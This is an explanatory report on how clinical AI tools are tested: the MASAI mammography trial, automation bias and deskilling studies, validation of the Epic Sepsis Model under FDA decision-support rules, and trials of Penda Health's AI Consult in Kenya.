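Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (not spread into the surrounding tissue). After the first MASAI results, commentators quoted by medwireNews (2023) asked whether the additional in situ cancers had been overdiagnosed. The final figures are fairly reassuring. Each group had only three low-grade cancers of the main in situ type, while the AI group had 12 more high-grade ones than the other group, which are likely to become invasive, and nine more of intermediate grade.

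The additional invasive cancers are harder to interpret. Most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. But 33 of the 53 additional cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says the findings suggest a real clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but the number of grade I cancers leaves some room for doubt.

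Later screening rounds could provide better evidence of whether AI finds dangerous cancers earlier. If it does, women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at their next screening. In the first round, the two groups had about the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above, 73 with AI and 76 without. MASAI has not shown whether AI-supported reading reduces deaths from breast cancer.

The results also come from one region of Sweden, one make of mammography machine and one AI program. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms, and they recalled few women by international standards. A programme with less experienced readers could get different results from the same software.

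### Readers who see wrong advice

The radiologists in MASAI often disagreed with the program. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra-high-risk, which helped keep false positives low. But the trial could not show how well they resisted wrong advice in general, because the researchers did not control when the program was wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) did control this, in an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, gives the results by experience:

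| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy over all 40 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | About 80% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | About 80% | 24.8% | 63% |
| Very experienced | About 80% | 45.5% | 70% |

The supposed AI system was right about 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. The inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists would therefore have done better by copying all of its ratings. They changed about a fifth of the correct ratings and failed to correct most of the wrong ones.

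The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in clinics. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust, and no patient depended on the answers in the experiment. The figures also compare ratings made with correct advice and ratings made with wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the images without advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, uses a narrower measure. It counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the wrong suggestion, which excludes unrelated mistakes.

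Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from just 30 readings, so the study does not show that experts are immune, and the results from Dratsch and colleagues suggest they are not.

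### Attempts to reduce automation bias

One remedy is to tell readers that the system makes mistakes, though the evidence for this is mixed. Kunar and Watson found in a 2023 experiment that describing a detection aid as fallible helped people find cancers. But the review for sonographers describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

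Another approach is to have readers form their own opinion first, as the radiologists in MASAI did before they switched on the AI's marks. The advice still influences them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, which is how such a system should help. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A reader who becomes more certain without looking again is less likely to notice a mistake that they and the AI have both made.

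Warnings can also make readers trust the system too little. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. A test of any remedy therefore needs to include correct advice as well as wrong advice, because if all the advice were wrong, a warning that made readers ignore the system completely would look like a success.

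### Working without the system after getting used to it

Wrong advice affects the case in front of the reader, but regular use of AI might also weaken the reader's performance without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

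At the end of 2021, the centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who rely on the program become less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using such a program, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

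The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that heavier workloads or other organisational changes could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

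Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% from before the program was introduced. This difference could be due to chance. It would also fit busier schedules or a different mix of patients lowering detection in every examination, or a loss of attention that the program only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the growths most likely to matter, did not change.

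Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
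| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the program. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. The inexperienced doctors did relatively few examinations in the last phase. They may also have improved through practice over the two years, which could hide a loss of skill.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it is more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, but it would be just as bad for patients examined on days without AI.

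Trainees are a separate case because they may never develop a skill that the program performs for them. The little evidence on this is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors.

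van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this safe if hospitals maintain the skills that doctors need when the system fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers agreed that their study could only generate hypotheses, and noted that automation has also weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

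A decline in unaided performance would also affect the trials used to justify these programs. If doctors alternate between working with and without AI, the control group may do worse than doctors who have never used it, which would make the program look more useful than it is. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but only if the baseline is unaided detection after AI was introduced. MASAI could have the same problem, because its radiologists read for both groups, but there is no clear sign of a decline. The control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 in the first 80,033 women and 5.0 in the whole trial.

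### Testing the reader and the system together

The accuracy of a reader with advice depends on three quantities:

accuracy of the pair = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of cases in which the system is right, a is the reader's accuracy in those cases, and b is the reader's accuracy when the system is wrong. Testing the system alone measures only p. Testing the reader alone does not measure a or b, because the advice changes what the reader does.

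In the BI-RADS experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the system was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, improving the system's accuracy from 70% to 90% would raise the radiologists' accuracy with its advice from 62% to 74%, still well below the system's own. The gain would be smaller if they trusted the better system more and checked it less, because they would catch fewer of its errors.

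AI support can also change sensitivity in opposite directions in different studies. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, it reduced radiologists' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut the average time for a double reading from 21 seconds to 13. In MASAI, sensitivity rose and specificity stayed the same. The image set in the first study contained far more cancers than a real screening programme, which may have made the radiologists unusually suspicious when they worked without AI.

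How a clinic uses the program also matters. Hernström and colleagues cite Swedish and Hungarian studies in which AI increased cancer detection by 4% to 5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that different software and the way MASAI presented scores and marks to radiologists may each explain part of the gap.

Evidence that an advisory program is safe therefore has to come from tests with the people who will use it, with the same display, instructions and rules for a second reading that they will have in practice. Engineers testing ACAS X can change their model of the pilot and rerun the simulations, but a screening trial needs real patients and years of follow-up.

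MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. By then there was a newer version of the AI software it had used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the older version, 1.7, with the newer one, 2.1, on mammograms from Norway's screening programme. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. These figures measure the software alone, so they do not show whether radiologists would find more cancers with the new version.

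## A sepsis alert used in hospitals before independent testing

Epic Systems, which makes one of the most widely used hospital record systems in the United States, released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that system in 2018. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before any outside team had published a large test of the model, whereas the MASAI researchers spent almost five years finding out whether radiologists could safely rely on a program's advice.

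### Why hospitals want an early warning

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that 1.7 million US adults are hospitalised with sepsis each year, and that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If 140 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, a 4% relative increase would mean about six more deaths. Treatment starts with antibiotics and fluids, which any hospital can give quickly once someone recognises the sepsis.

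Sepsis is difficult to recognise because no single test establishes it. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) count nearly one million hospital stays with sepsis a year, not 1.7 million. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. They usually infer that an infection was suspected if the record shows that a doctor ordered a culture to look for bacteria and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore doesn't count as a case.

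### What the model calculates

The software gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. The first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters, so the model is learned from data, although it is much simpler than a neural network.

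The real weights are proprietary, so the weights in this example are invented. Suppose the total starts at −4, a fast heart rate adds 1 and low blood pressure adds 1.2. The probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the total. A patient with neither sign has a probability of 1.8%, a fast heart rate alone raises it to 4.7%, and both signs together raise it to 14%. If the score is this percentage and the alert threshold is 6, only the patient with both signs triggers an alert.

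The second version's inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor, which was questionable because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. This was external validation, meaning a test on patients who had played no part in the model's development. With the threshold at 6, the results were as follows (some cells calculated from the published totals):

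| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Most of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught were already getting prompt treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so hospital staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. Frequent false alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings, including correct ones. Pilots had the same problem with nuisance alerts from TCAS.

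The study's main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC measures how well a score ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. For example, if two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2, the patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

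At the threshold of 6, the model was correct for 80% of hospital stays. MedCity News (2021) reported that it classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a common misreading of the AUC. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the alert is useful, because sepsis is uncommon and a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93% of stays.

### Epic's reply

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic responded that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

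The point about the threshold is partly right, because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, also used a threshold of 6 and described it as Epic's recommendation. The mortality figure is hard to assess without knowing what else the hospitals changed, since a hospital that introduces a sepsis alert may also retrain its staff or speed up its laboratory tests.

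Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Epic had developed the first version of the alert using billing codes. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but not the hour it began, so a score that rose only after treatment had started could be counted as an early warning.

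Epic also said that customers could see its accuracy figures on a website, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A hospital could therefore read the company's results before switching the model on, but it could not learn from them how the model would perform on its own patients.

### Whether the alert comes before the doctor's suspicion

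A warning is useful only if staff learn something new from it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models Before Onset of Treatment*, tested this at Michigan by removing the scores recorded after clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a culture. The AUC of the first version fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so it was slightly worse than chance at identifying patients who would turn out to have sepsis. The higher figure had apparently depended on information that came from the clinicians' suspicions.

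Ostermayer and colleagues found a similar problem with timing in two county emergency departments in Texas. Of 5,433 visits with sepsis, 41% had an alert at some point. When the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7%.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

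Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold in each system that would catch 60% of the cases analysed:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
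|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

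The new version did better than the old one in every system, and much better before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. The lead times apply only to patients the model correctly flagged, but even a lead of 1.4 hours could matter if each hour of delay raises the risk of death.

The 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the alert would catch, because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using scores from that period, but emergency departments still have to detect sepsis in these patients. At Michigan, the exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the threshold would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

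False alarms are still common. At Michigan, roughly seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. The results look worse when researchers judge each score separately rather than each hospital stay. On that basis, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. The per-prediction result matters because a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor has the current score, not the highest score the patient will reach during the stay.

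### Why the same model performs differently elsewhere

The four thresholds in the table range from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases analysed. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had more alerts than it needed to catch 60%.

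These differences are measured effects of distribution shift. The model did worst in the two systems whose data came only from large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. More patients at these hospitals developed sepsis after admission, when other illnesses and treatments can produce similar signs. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, an earlier study of the first version also found worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

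The length of a stay may also contribute. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score independently had a 1% chance of falsely crossing the threshold, 61% of patients with 93 scores would have at least one false alarm, compared with 10% of patients with 11 scores. Real scores are not independent, so the actual gap is smaller, but a longer stay still creates more opportunities for false alarms.

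### TREWS and Sepsis ImmunoScore

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Clinicians can confirm or dismiss each warning in the system, which records who responded and when. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use in five hospitals, where it monitored about 590,000 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

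The study was prospective, following patients while the system was in use. This is stronger evidence than an AUC calculated from old records because it measures what happened to patients. But the researchers did not assign quick responses at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival. The adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Both groups also had the alert, so the comparison estimates the benefit of a prompt response, not the benefit of having TREWS.

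Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, took a different route to market. In April 2024 it became the first AI-based diagnostic tool for sepsis that the FDA authorised through its De Novo process. It combines 22 measurements, including blood markers of inflammation, and places the patient in one of four risk groups for having or developing sepsis within 24 hours. In the maker's validation study, its AUC was 0.81 in patients from hospitals that had not supplied the development data.

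That figure is lower than the revised Epic model's, but the two are not comparable. ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctor already suspects an infection. Identifying who will develop sepsis is harder in this group than among all hospital patients, many of whom are in no danger. The restriction also avoids most of the alert burden, because the software gives a result only when a clinician wants one, but it means the software cannot help a patient whose infection nobody has suspected.

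### How an alert can avoid device review

Hospitals could use the Epic model without FDA review because Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions. The maker can decide that its product qualifies without applying for the exemption, though it may ask the FDA for an opinion.

The agency set out its reading of the conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), about four years after Epic released the model. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought this reading added limits that were not in the law. A revision, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), relaxed some of them in January 2026:

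| Condition in the law | FDA's reading in 2022 | Revision of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | Repeated measurements are a pattern | Routine vital signs taken on separate occasions are generally not a pattern |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information | The information is of a kind that clinicians normally discuss | Clinicians need not commonly discuss it if accepted sources support its relevance |
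| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Risk scores, single diagnoses and urgent alerts fail | Urgency no longer counts here, and the FDA will tolerate a single output if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| 4. The professional can review the basis of the advice and does not rely mainly on it | Urgent decisions fail because there is too little time for a review | Unchanged on urgency |

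It is hard to say whether the Epic model's inputs meet condition 1. The condition allows a single laboratory result and vital signs that a nurse takes on separate occasions. But in one of the FDA's examples, software analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the patient's record, and the FDA counts those readings as a pattern. Whether the model meets the condition could therefore depend on how often a ward records its measurements.

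The model probably meets condition 2. Age, diagnoses and laboratory results are ordinary medical information, and their relevance to sepsis is well established.

The alert fails condition 3 because it gives one score for one disease, which the 2022 guidance explicitly counted as a specific diagnostic output. Under the revision, this failure alone might no longer matter. An official says in the transcript of a public briefing, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single risk score where one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the remaining conditions.

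Condition 4 is the main obstacle. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information, and a sepsis alert is meant to make somebody act quickly. Clinicians would also need a plain account of the data, method and test results behind the score, along with the facts about the patient that produced it. The rule also applies to proprietary models and software built on language models.

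Both versions of the guidance list software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device. The status of a score without an alarm is less clear, for example if a hospital used the same model only to list patients for the daily ward meeting. At the briefing, the official said that software for acute care is not automatically a device, and that a prediction about the next 24 hours does not always fail condition 4. A maker could argue that a daily list leaves enough time for review, although the model would have the same error rate.

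The guidance is also not legally binding. It describes how the FDA interprets the law, but a company that disagrees can keep selling its product unless the agency takes action against it.

### Testing a model locally

Without a regulator's review, each hospital is left to check the model itself. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of surveyed hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run such tests, so patients at poorer hospitals are more likely to depend on a model that is untested there.

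The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues shows what a thorough local test involves. The hospital first adjusts the model to its past patients. It then chooses a definition of sepsis, compares later scores with later cases, and sets an alert threshold that gives staff a manageable number of alerts. It can also silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make an alert more likely to be right. A nurse's bedside check can then filter out some false alarms.

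A small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. If it admits 5,000 patients a year and 3.3% develop sepsis, it has 165 cases a year. A measured sensitivity of 60% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. With only four months of data, or 55 cases, the interval would be about 47% to 73%, too wide to show whether the model had become worse since the last check.

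The alerts can also distort the test. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the prediction may then count as correct partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the four health systems switched to the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. A hospital can avoid the problem by running a model with its scores hidden from staff before turning on the alerts. The four health systems could not do this with both versions at once because they already relied on the alerts in patient care.

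## Language models that advise on a diagnosis

The Epic model gives a score for only one disease. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can comment on almost any complaint because it has learned from a vast amount of text to write plausible answers. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has built one into its electronic patient records. The tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and points out possible mistakes.

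Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. These officers treat people of all ages and often have no senior doctor to consult.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda arrived at the design. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. The reply takes under three seconds on average and contains a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

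| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up window | Acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can keep or change the decision. If the clinician changes it, the model checks the record again.

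Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda corrected this without retraining the model, by rewriting the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each record. These instructions include summaries of guidelines and examples of each colour.

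### The study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. For those without it, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although the figures for the two groups add up to 39,579.

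To count errors, the researchers sent the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who did not know that the study concerned an AI tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results from 1 March onwards, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool:

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (95% interval) | Visits with an error, without the tool (calculated) | With the tool (calculated) |
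|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 49% |

The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits in the AI group. Few of these errors seem to have affected how patients felt. Penda telephoned patients eight days later, and only about 39% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

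Whether patients seek care elsewhere is a poor measure of treatment quality. Among patients given inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, even if it doesn't help them.

In the first month, errors in history and examination were 17% less common with the tool, and errors in tests were 14% less common. The tool had little measurable effect on diagnosis and treatment, where errors were 6% and 4% less common and both confidence intervals included zero. Clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the group that could not see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed them all how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits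 with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. The main results therefore reflect both the tool and a management campaign, and a clinic that only installed the software might not get them.

### Better notes or better care

The physicians judged care only from the clinicians' notes, so a clinician who listens to a child's chest but does not record it gets a lower score than one who does both. AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction was in errors of history and examination, where complete notes matter most. Some of the improvement was probably in care as well as in record-keeping, because the physicians also found fewer wrong medications in the AI group.

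Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they did not know which group a visit belonged to, their disagreement would be more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

Korom and colleagues also used two OpenAI models to rate the visits. These ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. But the clinicians in the AI group had spent weeks adjusting their notes to meet the standards of another OpenAI model, so a similar model might give higher ratings for those habits whether or not they helped patients. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

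OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. All but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have affected the results, but a separate trial was a stronger test.

### The randomised trial published in 2026

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

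The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures, without knowing who had used the tool.

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant.

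An adjustment can reverse a result when the groups have different mixes of clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, for example, the trial had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while at Kawangware it had 24 without and 329 with. Here is an invented example in which the tool prevents a fifth of failures at both clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
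| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The total makes the tool look harmful because most patients treated with it attended the clinic where failures were common. Agweyu and colleagues report that their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement between clinics is weaker support than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

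The trial was also too small. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, although the earlier study had found only 13% fewer treatment errors. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and may have kept what they learned from it.

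The family physicians also reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on this result. But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so a better treatment plan in the notes may not mean that the patient received better treatment.

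The tool made little measurable difference to specific decisions. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. The rates of newly diagnosed high blood pressure were also similar, and neither difference was statistically significant. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

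### Wrong alerts and ignored alerts

The trial's expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of visits had a red alert, as at the end of the first study, and each had only one, clinicians would see nearly 6,000 questionable alerts a year. Automation bias could lead some clinicians to follow these alerts.

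Ignoring good advice seems to have been more common. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the red alerts completely, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

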